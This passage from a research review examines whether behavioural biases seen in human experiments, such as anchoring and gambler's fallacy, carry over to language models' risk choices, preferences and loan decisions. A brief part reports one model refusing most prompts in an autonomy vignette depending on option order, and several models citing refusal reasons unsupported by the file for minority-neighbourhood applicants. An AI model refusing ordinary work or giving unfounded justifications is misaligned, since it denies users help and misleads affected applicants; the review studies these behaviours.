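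Kessler and Vesterlund reply that most experimenters mean to predict only the direction of an effect, which removes much of the disagreement. Levitt and List concede that laboratory results can be useful when a theory links them to the new setting. They also concede that field data need the same caution, since a finding about sumo wrestlers doesn't automatically apply to anyone else. Al-Ubaydli and List take a stricter view in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, concluding that economists can't say anything strong about generalising from the laboratory until they have run more field experiments that connect it to natural settings.

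### House prices and loan files

Anchoring has persisted in at least one setting closer to real work. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had students and estate agents tour and appraise a house, giving participants different listing prices. Both groups' appraisals rose with the listing price, so neither professional experience nor a visit to the property removed the effect. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% among estate agents, nearly twice the 36% from the wheel of fortune. Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found that negotiators who knew the property business often gave too little weight to pricing information that was hard to process, and based their expectations on the seller's asking price.

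The agents in these appraisal tasks weren't buying the house or lending against it, so they lost nothing if their estimates were wrong. A listing price can also be evidence, like an earlier reviewer's figure in a loan file, so part of that 67% may be sensible. The appraisals alone aren't enough to tell how much.

The best evidence on lending concerns a different bias, the gambler's fallacy, which is the belief that a run of one outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely. Someone with this belief expects tails after three heads, and a loan officer with it would expect a weak application after a strong one.

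Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this pattern in an experiment that other researchers had run with loan officers from Indian banks. The officers had worked in banking for ten years on average. In each session they approved or rejected six real applications that banks had already processed, in random order. Because the order was random, an officer's decision on one file should have had no bearing on the next. The experiment also varied the officers' pay, in rupees per file:

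| Pay scheme | Approve a loan that performed | Approve a loan that did not | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Stronger | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Strongest | 50 | −100 | 0 |

Under flat pay, officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had just approved the previous one. Chen and colleagues calculate that the order of the files reversed 2.6% of decisions. Among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of applications in their other sessions, the gap was 23 points and the share of reversed decisions was 9%. Under the two stronger incentive schemes, the effect across all officers was too small to distinguish from zero, though officers with moderate approval rates still showed a gap of 5 points. Officers who had more experience or spent longer on a file showed less of the bias.

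Flat pay gave officers no financial reason to reject any loan, but they still rejected many, and the original researchers chose it to imitate the weak incentives that loan officers in India actually face. A bigger problem is that most sessions contained exactly four loans that had performed and two that had not, so an officer who worked this out would be right to expect a bad file after a good one. However, the officers were told only that the files came at random from a large pool. Anyone exploiting the pattern should also have done so most when accuracy paid best, but the effect was weaker then.

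The officers knew that their decisions affected no real applicant. Chen and colleagues also studied American asylum judges, who decide whether people face deportation. The judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case. The gap rose to 3.3 points when judges with moderate grant rates heard two cases of the same legal type on the same day. Baseball umpires showed a similar pattern, and the effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the right call is least obvious. The bias appeared despite high stakes and long experience, but mostly in close cases. Chen and colleagues can't rule out the related explanation that an ordinary case looks worse after a good one.

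A model could show the same pattern only if it received information from earlier applications. This can happen when a lender sends applications in batches or keeps a single conversation running all day, but not when each application goes in a separate prompt. Models aren't paid, so the human evidence on incentives doesn't show that promising a model a bonus for accuracy would help.

### Experienced traders and government letters

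The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one owns it. A simple test gives each participant one of two goods at random and offers to swap it for the other. About half should accept, since about half will have received the good they like less, but usually far fewer do. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) found that the most experienced traders, who made six or more trades a month and had usually done so for years, didn't show this reluctance.

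The reason experience helped is less clear. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* separates uncertainty about which good one prefers from uncertainty about trading, and proposes that the second matters more. On that account, the dealers had become comfortable with trading rather than better at judging value. A language model has trained on descriptions of many trades but has not gained or lost anything from them, so it isn't clear whether to expect it to behave like the dealers or the novices. Experience also may not remove every bias. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) found that arbitrary numbers still influenced people who made repeated valuations in a market.

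Some effects shrink for reasons that have little to do with the setting. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example through a simpler letter or a reminder, but leaves the options and financial incentives largely unchanged. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with every eligible trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science in government. The outcome was always whether a person took a particular action, such as getting a vaccine or joining a savings plan.

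| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | about 505,000 | about 23.5 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average effect (percentage points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |

In trials published in academic journals, nudges had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points, six times the 1.4-point average in trials run by two large US nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result were one-tenth as likely to be published as trials with one, and that the journal average would have been 3.9 points without this selection. By that estimate, selective publication accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Small samples increased the bias, because a small trial reaches significance only if its measured effect is large, either because the nudge is strong or by chance. Differences in the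 kinds of nudges explained most of the rest of the gap.

These findings are a reason not to take published effects at face value, but they don't compare the laboratory with the field, since both groups consisted of randomised trials. The same caution applies to research on models. Small samples are less of a worry there, because researchers can easily put the same question to a model thousands of times. But a team that tries twenty prompts and writes up only the three with striking results will exaggerate the bias, however many times it runs each prompt.

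### Cautious choices in the laboratory and at home

The human equivalent of prediction across models is whether people who are cautious with an experimenter's lotteries are also cautious with their own money.

Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, tested whether they do on 1,122 members of a representative Dutch panel. Each person took one of five common measures of risk attitude. The simplest asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the most complicated used two long lists of lottery choices. Everyone then did three laboratory tasks framed as financial decisions: dividing €100 among investments, insuring €10 against loss, and choosing between a fixed-rate and a variable-rate mortgage. Surveys provided data on their real lives, covering savings, risky investments, investment property,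 financial insurance, choice of a higher health insurance deductible, and self-employment.

Most of the measures predicted choices in the investment and mortgage tasks. Only one predicted choices in the insurance task, even though that task was itself a choice among simple lotteries, so changing the framing was enough to weaken the link. None of the measures was significantly related to any of the six behaviours outside the laboratory. When Charness and colleagues pooled the measures that used real payments, they found weak hints of a relation for financial insurance and for investment property, but more cautious people were slightly more likely to own investment property, the opposite of what would be expected.

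Charness and colleagues calculated that the study was too small to rule out a relation for five of the six behaviours. But the estimated relations were tiny. For example, a difference of one standard deviation in measured risk attitude went with a difference of only about 4% of a standard deviation in savings. A much larger study might find a real relation, but one this small would be too weak to predict what a particular person will do. Earlier studies gave mixed results. In one large survey that Charness and colleagues cite, people's own ratings of their willingness to take risks were related to owning stocks, being self-employed and smoking.

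The gap appears in charitable giving as well as in decisions about risk. Levitt and List describe a study in which people gave 60% of their laboratory money to charities they had never given to before.

Charness and colleagues offer several explanations, not all of which apply to models. Households often make large financial decisions together, and many take professional advice, so one person's attitude to risk may have little influence on the outcome. This explanation doesn't apply to a model working alone. But people outside the laboratory also have to judge the risks for themselves, whereas in a lottery they are given the probabilities. A model that recommends a portfolio faces the same difficulty. Its answers to lotteries with stated odds could be perfectly consistent and still be a poor guide to its recommendations, which also depend on its estimate of the chance of a crash.

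### From people to models

The evidence on people justifies testing a model for the same bias in realistic work, and it helps with the design of the test. The umpires' errors are a reason to include borderline cases, and the loan officers' errors are a reason to vary the order of the files. The estate agents' appraisals suggest that a detailed, realistic file does not by itself make an irrelevant number harmless.

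The human evidence doesn't justify an estimate of how large the effect will be in a language model. Even among people, its size varied with pay, experience and the difficulty of the case. Applying a human remedy to a model is riskier still, because the same error can have different causes. Pay for accuracy probably made the loan officers examine each file more carefully, and years of trading may have made dealers comfortable with exchange. If a model anchors because every number in the prompt affects the probability of its answer, neither remedy addresses the cause. The dealers' results therefore don't show that a model will lose its biases in a real market.

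Human experiments are also a poor guide to where a model is safe. The models that leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas had a bias that the human participants lacked, and a lender that tested only for known human errors would have missed it.

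## Do a model's laboratory choices predict its choices in other settings?

The most direct test is to give the same model a laboratory task and a task closer to real work, then compare its choices. In studies that have done this, a model's answers to a simple gamble often stay the same when the gamble is reworded, but they can change with the stakes, the beneficiary or the surrounding story. Most of these studies measure preferences, such as attitudes to risk or concern for others, rather than cognitive biases. A preference can reasonably vary between settings, so a difference isn't always a fault in the model.

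### Steady answers to one small gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, first offered models a choice between a guaranteed 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They then changed details that shouldn't affect a settled attitude to risk. In 37 variants they reworded the prompt without changing its information, for example by writing "5 in 10 times" instead of "50% chance". In 31 others they added a sentence, such as one saying a financial adviser would review the answer. They also swapped the order of the options, showed the guaranteed amounts together or one at a time, and changed the reply format.

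| Spread in the certainty equivalent (tokens) | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, repeated | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Reworded prompt | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format of reply | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

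The first row is a standard deviation, and the others are the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents across the versions. Lower figures therefore mean steadier answers, and Opus 5 is the least steady of the four. Mikaelson and colleagues write that it is "substantially more stable" than the others, but their figures show the opposite. The rows for rewordings and added sentences also leave out the 20% of variants that differed most, so even where the figure is zero, an occasional phrasing could still change the answer.

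Older models were less consistent and more cautious. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure 10 tokens would have a certainty equivalent of 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more consistent and closer to risk-neutral because they calculate the average payoff and pick the larger number, which gives the same result however the question is worded. In support, they found that early models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt showed all the sure amounts at once or asked for reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

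If that explanation is right, the steadiness belongs to a method for solving puzzles with stated odds, which a loan file seldom supplies.

### From ten dollars to ten million

The next experiment used dollars and varied only the scale. Each gamble paid either half its average or one and a half times its average, so the smallest paid $5 or $15 and the largest $5 million or $15 million. The prompt stated the average, which rules out poor arithmetic as an explanation for cautious answers. Mikaelson and colleagues measured caution as a risk premium, the share of the average payoff that a model gives up for certainty:

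risk premium = (average payoff − certainty equivalent) ÷ average payoff

| Approximate risk premium | $10 average | $10 million average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |

Two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake size. The frontier models all became more risk-averse as the stakes grew. At the largest stakes, Sonnet 5 treated a sure $7.6 million as equal to a gamble worth $10 million on average.

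Growing caution is compatible with expected utility theory. Suppose a person owns $100,000 and their utility is the logarithm of total wealth, a common textbook assumption. Their certainty equivalent for the largest gamble, in millions of dollars, is √(5.1 × 15.1) − 0.1, or about 8.68, which is 13% below the average. A more cautious person with the same wealth, whose utility is −1 divided by total wealth, gives up about 25%. The models' answers at $10 million all fall within or below that range of discounts.

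Sonnet 5's choices on the small gambles are harder to defend. When the gamble pays $5 or $15, the same two people would give up only a small fraction of a cent for certainty, while Sonnet 5 gave up about a dollar. The prompt doesn't say how much the player owns, and somebody with almost nothing might reasonably take the sure money. For anyone else, these choices, unlike the prudent ones at $10 million, look like a bias. Yet they would count as the less serious error on a test that treated all departures from the average payoff alike.

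The result also suggests that small trial runs can mislead. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral fund manager who tests a model on a small sum, then hands over the whole portfolio and finds the model much more cautious than expected. The manager couldn't have foreseen this by checking that the model gave steady answers to reworded prompts, since GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were almost perfectly steady with tokens and still changed with the stakes.

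### Tokens for itself, tokens for a person

A model that advises or bargains usually acts for someone else, so Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the token gamble with the tokens going to the model itself, a human or another AI system. For the human and the other AI system, they asked the model to estimate what the recipient would prefer. Lower certainty equivalents mean more caution.

| Certainty equivalent (tokens) | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
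|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models tested were more cautious when choosing for a person than when choosing for themselves. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5, showed no meaningful difference. Most people dislike risk, so there is some reason for caution when choosing for a stranger whose preferences are unknown. Those four models therefore didn't necessarily reason better, and may have failed to account for whom they were choosing for.

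Some models became even more cautious when each of the person's tokens was worth $10. Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted by 0.39 tokens when the beneficiary changed from itself to a person, and by another 0.67 when the tokens became money. The total shift was 1.06, the sum of the two. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the effects also added up in the other models, with no evidence that the effects of beneficiary and money depended on each other. Kessler and Vesterlund require this kind of independence before the size of an effect can carry over to other settings, but the evidence here covers only two changes to one abstract gamble.

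The layout of the test affected Opus 5's choices more than whose tokens were at stake. Its certainty equivalent differed by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately, and by about 1.1 tokens depending on whether the tokens were its own or a person's.

### The teachers' pension fund

Mikaelson and colleagues then put the gambles into vignettes, short realistic scenarios with a stated purpose and people whom the outcome would affect. Some vignettes concerned human affairs such as medicine, farming and transport, and others an AI system's own resources or freedom of action. They measured the effect of the story by comparing each model's answer with its answer to a bare gamble with the same average and spread.

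For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, only the investment vignette, which involved a pension fund, moved the answer clearly away from the one given in the bare gamble. The bare gamble was a good guide to these models' choices about crops and buses.

In the pension vignette, the model manages the retirement savings of public school teachers. One fund returns a sure 5.5% a year for ten years. The other has an even chance of returning 12% a year or only 2%. Compounding gives these results:

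| | Annual return | Value of $100 after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Sure fund | 5.5% | $171 |
| Risky fund, good outcome | 12% | $311 |
| Risky fund, bad outcome | 2% | $122 |
| Risky fund, average of the two | 7% | $216 |

Other versions of the vignette varied the sure return to find the point at which each model switched between it and the risky fund. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were "strongly" risk-averse here, meaning that they gave up more than 20% of the average return to avoid risk. They chose as if the risky fund, which returns 7% on average, were worth no more than a sure return of about 5.6%.

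An investor who turns down the risky fund for a sure 5.5% a year ends up, on average, with $45 less for every $100 invested. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't quite justify that choice. An investor with logarithmic utility from the final sum would find the risky fund as good as a sure 6.9% a year, and a more cautious investor, whose utility is −1 divided by the final sum, would find it as good as a sure 5.8%. Both would therefore choose the risky fund over 5.5%, though the second only narrowly.

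A pension fund's obligations, however, can reverse the answer. If the pension fund will owe $160 in ten years for every $100 it holds now, the sure fund covers this with $11 to spare, while the risky fund has an even chance of falling $38 short. A manager whose first duty is to pay the pensions should then take the sure fund. If the pension fund will owe $180 instead, the sure fund is certain to fall short, while the risky one has an even chance of covering the debt, so the same manager should take the risky fund.

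The vignette doesn't state the fund's obligations, so neither choice is demonstrably wrong, and it would be a mistake to call the cautious one a bias. Opus 5 was also cautious here. In a version where the sure return was 6%, it gave as its reasons that a decade at 2% would probably leave the fund short, that the teachers hadn't agreed to the gamble, and that spreading the money among several managers would be better than either option. This is recognisable fiduciary reasoning, but it assumes that 6% is enough, which a careful human manager would have checked first. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the choice.

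Across all the scenarios, the story influenced newer models' choices less than older models'. Context clearly shifted Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in 13 of 21 test conditions and GPT-4o's in 10, but only the pension vignette clearly shifted their successors' answers. Most of the older models calculated the average payoff correctly even when the story led them to choose against it. Among the answers that followed the average, the share that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% to 93% between the older and newer GPT models. A model that ignores the story is easier to predict from a laboratory gamble, but ignoring whose pension is at stake does not obviously make it a better pension manager.

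Models also answered more consistently when a vignette stated clear consequences. When the low outcome triggered a stated event, such as the seizure of a bank, rewording the prompt moved the switching point by 1% to 6% of the range on offer. When the low outcome was only a smaller quantity and the prompt didn't say how much it mattered, rewording moved the switching point by 15% to 24%. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is consistent when the scenario allows it to follow a single rule. If so, a fixed lending limit should produce more consistent decisions than an instruction to lend prudently.

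### Does the most cautious model stay the most cautious?

A buyer choosing between models needs their ranking by caution to carry over from the laboratory, even if the size of their caution doesn't. In the Rethink Priorities results, the ranking of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 depended on the test. Opus 5 was more cautious when the models chose tokens for themselves, with a certainty equivalent of 9.10 against 9.50 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was more cautious in dollar gambles. Opus 5 was by far the more cautious in the vignettes, which had no significant effect on Sonnet 5. The dollar gambles also had a narrower spread relative to their average, so they differed from the token gambles in more than currency.

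A model's laboratory choices may not predict even those of its next version. Opus 5 answered all 17,750 prompts, while its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In a vignette about how much autonomy to accept, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first in the prompt and 1% when the sure option came first.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, reached a more favourable result with six slightly older models. Each model steered a drone through wind and obstacles, assigned urgency levels to patients, and divided money among investments. At each step it first rated the danger, then chose one of five actions, from cautious to aggressive. The researchers fitted a curve relating each model's actions to its danger ratings. The curve's height measured the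 model's risk attitude, and its slope measured how strongly the model's choices responded to danger.

The six models had the same order of boldness in the medical and investment tasks, and five of them kept that order in the drone task. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most cautious in the first two tasks and the most aggressive in the drone task. Because of Grok 4, the agreement in ranking between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. The slopes didn't keep a consistent order across the tasks.

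This is the best evidence that a laboratory measure could rank models correctly for other work. Unlike a list of gambles, the method separates a model's rating of the danger from its choice of what to do about it. But the agreement across all three tasks is perfect only when the one model that broke the pattern is left out. All three tasks also used the same sequence of rating and choosing, so a model's tendency to pick middling or extreme options on a five-step scale could carry over from one task to another and look like an attitude to risk.

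A consistent attitude could come from something inside the model that many tasks share. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, looked for such a shared component in Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. They recorded which gambles it preferred, found the pattern of internal activity that best matched those preferences, and added or subtracted that pattern while the model ran. This changed its choices between new gambles, as expected. It also changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 real activities were, from betting on horses to trusting a stranger with personal information, and the way it wrote about them. At least in this model, laboratory choices and everyday judgements about risk therefore depend partly on the same internal activity. But the intervention worked best at late stages of processing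 for choices and at earlier stages for ratings, and the experiment doesn't show that the two vary together without intervention.

### Generous on the questionnaire, selfish in the game

Bargaining involves another preference, the weight a model gives to the other side's result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measured this preference in two ways in three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models first completed fifteen sets of choice tasks, ten of them established in research on people. The tasks included dividing money with another person and paying to cancel pollution permits. The models then played three games of one to five rounds each against a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed.

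To compare the two, the researchers described every outcome with one utility function. Leaving out a scaling constant, it is

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × |own payoff − partner's payoff| + e × environmental benefit

The weight a measures altruism. At 0 the model gives weight only to its own payoff, and at 0.5 it weights its own and the other player's equally. The weights m, q and e measure how strongly money, inequality and the environment affect its choices. The researchers estimated these weights together with habits such as short-sighted planning and repeating the previous move, to avoid mistaking poor decisions for selfish ones.

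In one of the games, a public goods game, how much a player contributes depends on their altruism, a. Suppose that each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner. The player then loses 0.4 tokens for each one contributed, while the two players' total rises by 0.4. A player with a = 0.5 values contributing a token at 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.2, so they contribute everything, while a player with a = 0 values it at −0.4 and contributes nothing.

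All three models had an altruism weight of about 0.5 on the fifteen sets of choice tasks, but close to zero in the games. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games than the choice tasks had suggested. Planning several moves ahead doesn't fully explain the gap, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, every model in every game earned more for itself than its answers to the choice tasks predicted.

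Choices in one game were better predictors of choices in another. Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 personas, with instructions ranging from complete self-interest to complete concern for others. They fitted weights and decision habits to the choices in one game, then used them unchanged to predict choices in another. In most cases, the predictions were at least as accurate as assuming that the model followed its persona's instructions perfectly. They were somewhat less accurate for Qwen in the game about sharing a limited resource, and for Muse when the researchers used that game to predict choices in the public goods game.

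Abels and colleagues tested only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so it is unknown how much of the agreement depends on the wording. The personas also differed from one another more than ordinary commercial models do, which makes their choices easier to tell apart. Still, the comparison supports testing a model in a situation with the same incentives as the intended use. A model that splits money evenly in a questionnaire may keep as much as it can when another player is involved.

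Federal Reserve research suggests that the wording of the task contributes to such gaps. Palmer and co-authors (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits in simple allocation games, and avoided inequality more strongly than people do in similar experiments. When they hid the social context, the models' choices shifted towards the largest payoff. Inequality had little effect on the choices of the three models that Abels and colleagues tested in either setting, so this aversion isn't universal.

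### From stated preferences to advice and work

A model's stated preferences sometimes predict its behaviour almost perfectly. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which entity they preferred in every possible pair from a list of 72. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which entity in a pair to give money to. The correlation between a model's preferences and its donation advice ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. When a user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice when the question involved an entity they preferred less.

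The link was weaker on tasks less like the original question. The models answered reading-comprehension questions after being told that correct answers would earn money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy for the most and least preferred entities differed by less than one percentage point. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches or computer security work, but they had too few trials to rule out a small one.

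Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their longer writing. They fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the pairwise choices not used to fit them. They then asked the models for essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work written after a direct request for more effort won 76.8% of comparisons, which shows that the models were able to write better and that the judges could detect the improvement.

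Asking a model for advice on donations is nearly the same as asking about its preferences, except that a user is involved. Translation quality is a different kind of behaviour, and loan decisions and investment advice fall somewhere between the two. The donation prompt also described the choice as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to follow its own preferences. A lender's instructions would probably discourage that.

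These results also depend on the method of asking. Researchers who test whether a model's stated values match its choices in context usually force it to pick one of two answers. Because a forced choice can create a preference where the model has none, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) varied the method across 24 models and included versions that allowed a neutral answer. A mismatch between what a model says and what it does may come partly from how the question is asked.

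### Whether these results apply to anchoring and other biases

A preference is only one ingredient of a decision, and cognitive biases often affect the other, which is belief. Suppose, as an invented example, that a repaid loan earns a bank $5,000 and a default costs it $45,000. If p is the probability of default, lending pays on average when

(1 − p) × 5,000 > p × 45,000

which is true whenever p is below 10%. A model refuses an applicant whose true probability of default is 8%. It may have put the probability at 12%, perhaps because an irrelevant number pulled its estimate up. Or it may have estimated 8% correctly but treated a default as if it cost $60,000, which lowers the cut-off to 7.7%. The refusal is the same, but the first cause is an error of judgement and the second is a preference that the bank may or may not share.

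In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a diagnostic decision. They then calculated how much weight on missed illnesses, false alarms and postponed decisions best explained each model's choices. The models were fairly consistent by this measure, but none could accurately describe the weights that explained its own decisions, and all had trouble adopting different weights when the prompt specified them. A model's description of how it weighs a bad loan against a lost customer is therefore a poor substitute for observing its lending decisions.

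Most of the studies above concern preferences, so they are relevant to loss aversion and caution about sure gains, but much less so to anchoring, which affects beliefs. The main exception is Mikaelson and colleagues' use of 37 rewordings, which amounts to a test for framing effects. Three of the four frontier models barely changed their choices. But the rewordings didn't turn gains into losses, as the classic framing problems do, and Mikaelson and colleagues expect that models would respond to that change.

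A bias could also carry over better than a preference does. A certainty equivalent reflects everything in the scenario that makes a model more or less cautious. An anchoring index compares two versions of the same scenario, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. If a lending prompt lowers a model's valuation by $20,000 whichever anchor it contains, the index stays the same. The index changes only if the prompt makes the model more or less sensitive to the anchor, and better evidence in the file might well do that. The unstable preferences in these studies don't show whether that happens.

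Testing whether a model's laboratory biases carry over requires building the conditions that trigger them into a realistic task. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that can search for information. It tests anchoring by changing which information comes first, and confirmation bias by supplying a hypothesis in advance. It tests the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of the money or effort already put into it, by starting the agent with a history of dead ends. An agent researching a borrower or a company could encounter all three situations in the same task.

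## Do these biases appear when models assess loan applications?

Researchers have tested language models on loan applications several times, almost always for disparities between groups. They found that some models refuse applicants more often, or charge them more, because of their race or details that hint at it. Researchers do not appear to have published experiments on whether an irrelevant number, a default option or a change of wording alters a model's credit decisions. The best evidence on cognitive bias in lending therefore comes from similar tasks, such as grading work that already has a score.

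### One applicant, two neighbourhoods

In November 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published a paired test using 8,373 mortgage applications from 2023. Each application appeared once with its real neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood from the same metropolitan area. The real neighbourhoods were mostly Black, mostly Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. Along with details of the neighbourhood, the prompt gave the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan-to-value ratio.

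The researchers gave both versions to four small open models, first with no instruction about bias and then with each of three anti-bias instructions. The table shows how much more often each model refused the minority-neighbourhood version, in percentage points averaged over fifteen combinations of state and group.

| Gap in refusal rates (points) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-Open-Finance 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
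|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| "Obey fair-lending law" | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| "Ignore the neighbourhood" | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| "You are a fair-lending examiner" | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The largest gap in refusal rates for any state and group was 20.6 percentage points. In New York, Llama 3.1 refused about 55% of applications when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 34% of the same applications when it was white. Training on financial text didn't remove the problem in Llama-Open-Finance, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted for finance.

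None of the anti-bias instructions helped all four models. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap. Qwen2.5 did worst when told to obey the law.

These gaps are much larger than the 1 to 2 points that *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports among real lenders after accounting for the applicant's observable risk. But the lenders' gap concerns the applicant's own race rather than the neighbourhood, and it covers all kinds of applicants, whereas a lender had already refused every application in Agarwal and colleagues' sample. The neighbourhood is more likely to change the decision when an applicant is weak or borderline, so the gap would probably be smaller among ordinary applicants.

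The prompt may also have enlarged the gap. It listed the minority share as a percentage among the application details, where a model could easily treat it as a factor in the decision. It also left out credit score, savings and employment history, so the neighbourhood made up a large part of the information the model received. The four models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Agarwal and colleagues note that lenders are more likely to use larger ones. The researchers also put every prompt in a chat format that three of the models hadn't been trained on, which could have made the anti-bias instructions in particular less effective.

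### Reasons for refusing the same applicant

When a model refused an application, it had to choose from nine standard reasons, such as the debt ratio, credit history or collateral. Agarwal and colleagues compared these reasons in the pairs where a model had refused both versions. An audit that counted only refusals would have found almost no difference in how Mistral treated neighbourhoods, but the model gave an average of 3.47 reasons for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 2.56 for the white neighbourhoods paired with them.

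Some of the extra reasons had no support in the file. Llama-Open-Finance listed the applicant's credit history as a problem in 52.6% of cases for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, against 45.9% for the versions with white neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. Llama 3.1 cited collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, even though the loan was the same share of the property's value. Citing collateral is a little easier to defend, because location can affect how readily a lender could resell a house.

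"Other" is the least useful reason for an applicant because it doesn't show what to fix or dispute. Mistral chose it for 51.3% of the New York applications with Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of their counterparts with white neighbourhoods. Across all four models, "Other" was significantly more common for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. With the instruction to obey fair-lending law, this rose to 35 of the 60.

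Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with those the real lender had given:

overlap = reasons on both lists ÷ reasons on either list

If the lender cited only debt, and the model cited debt, collateral and "Other", the overlap is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. The average overlap was between 0.21 and 0.40, and for three of the models it tended to be slightly lower with the minority neighbourhood. The minority neighbourhood was the real one, so the lender mostly had not cited the extra reasons, which seem to come from the models rather than from the lender's practice.

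### Stated race, names and newer models

In an earlier study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real loan applications, stating outright that the applicant was Black or white and giving one of three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them.

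Because the researchers varied the credit score as well, they could express the racial gap in the same units. Raising the score by 61 points increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so being Black had the same effect on approval as losing

8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61 ≈ 120 points

of credit score. The interest-rate gap was equivalent to about 30 points. All eight models in the study recommended higher rates for Black applicants, though not all of them approved fewer.

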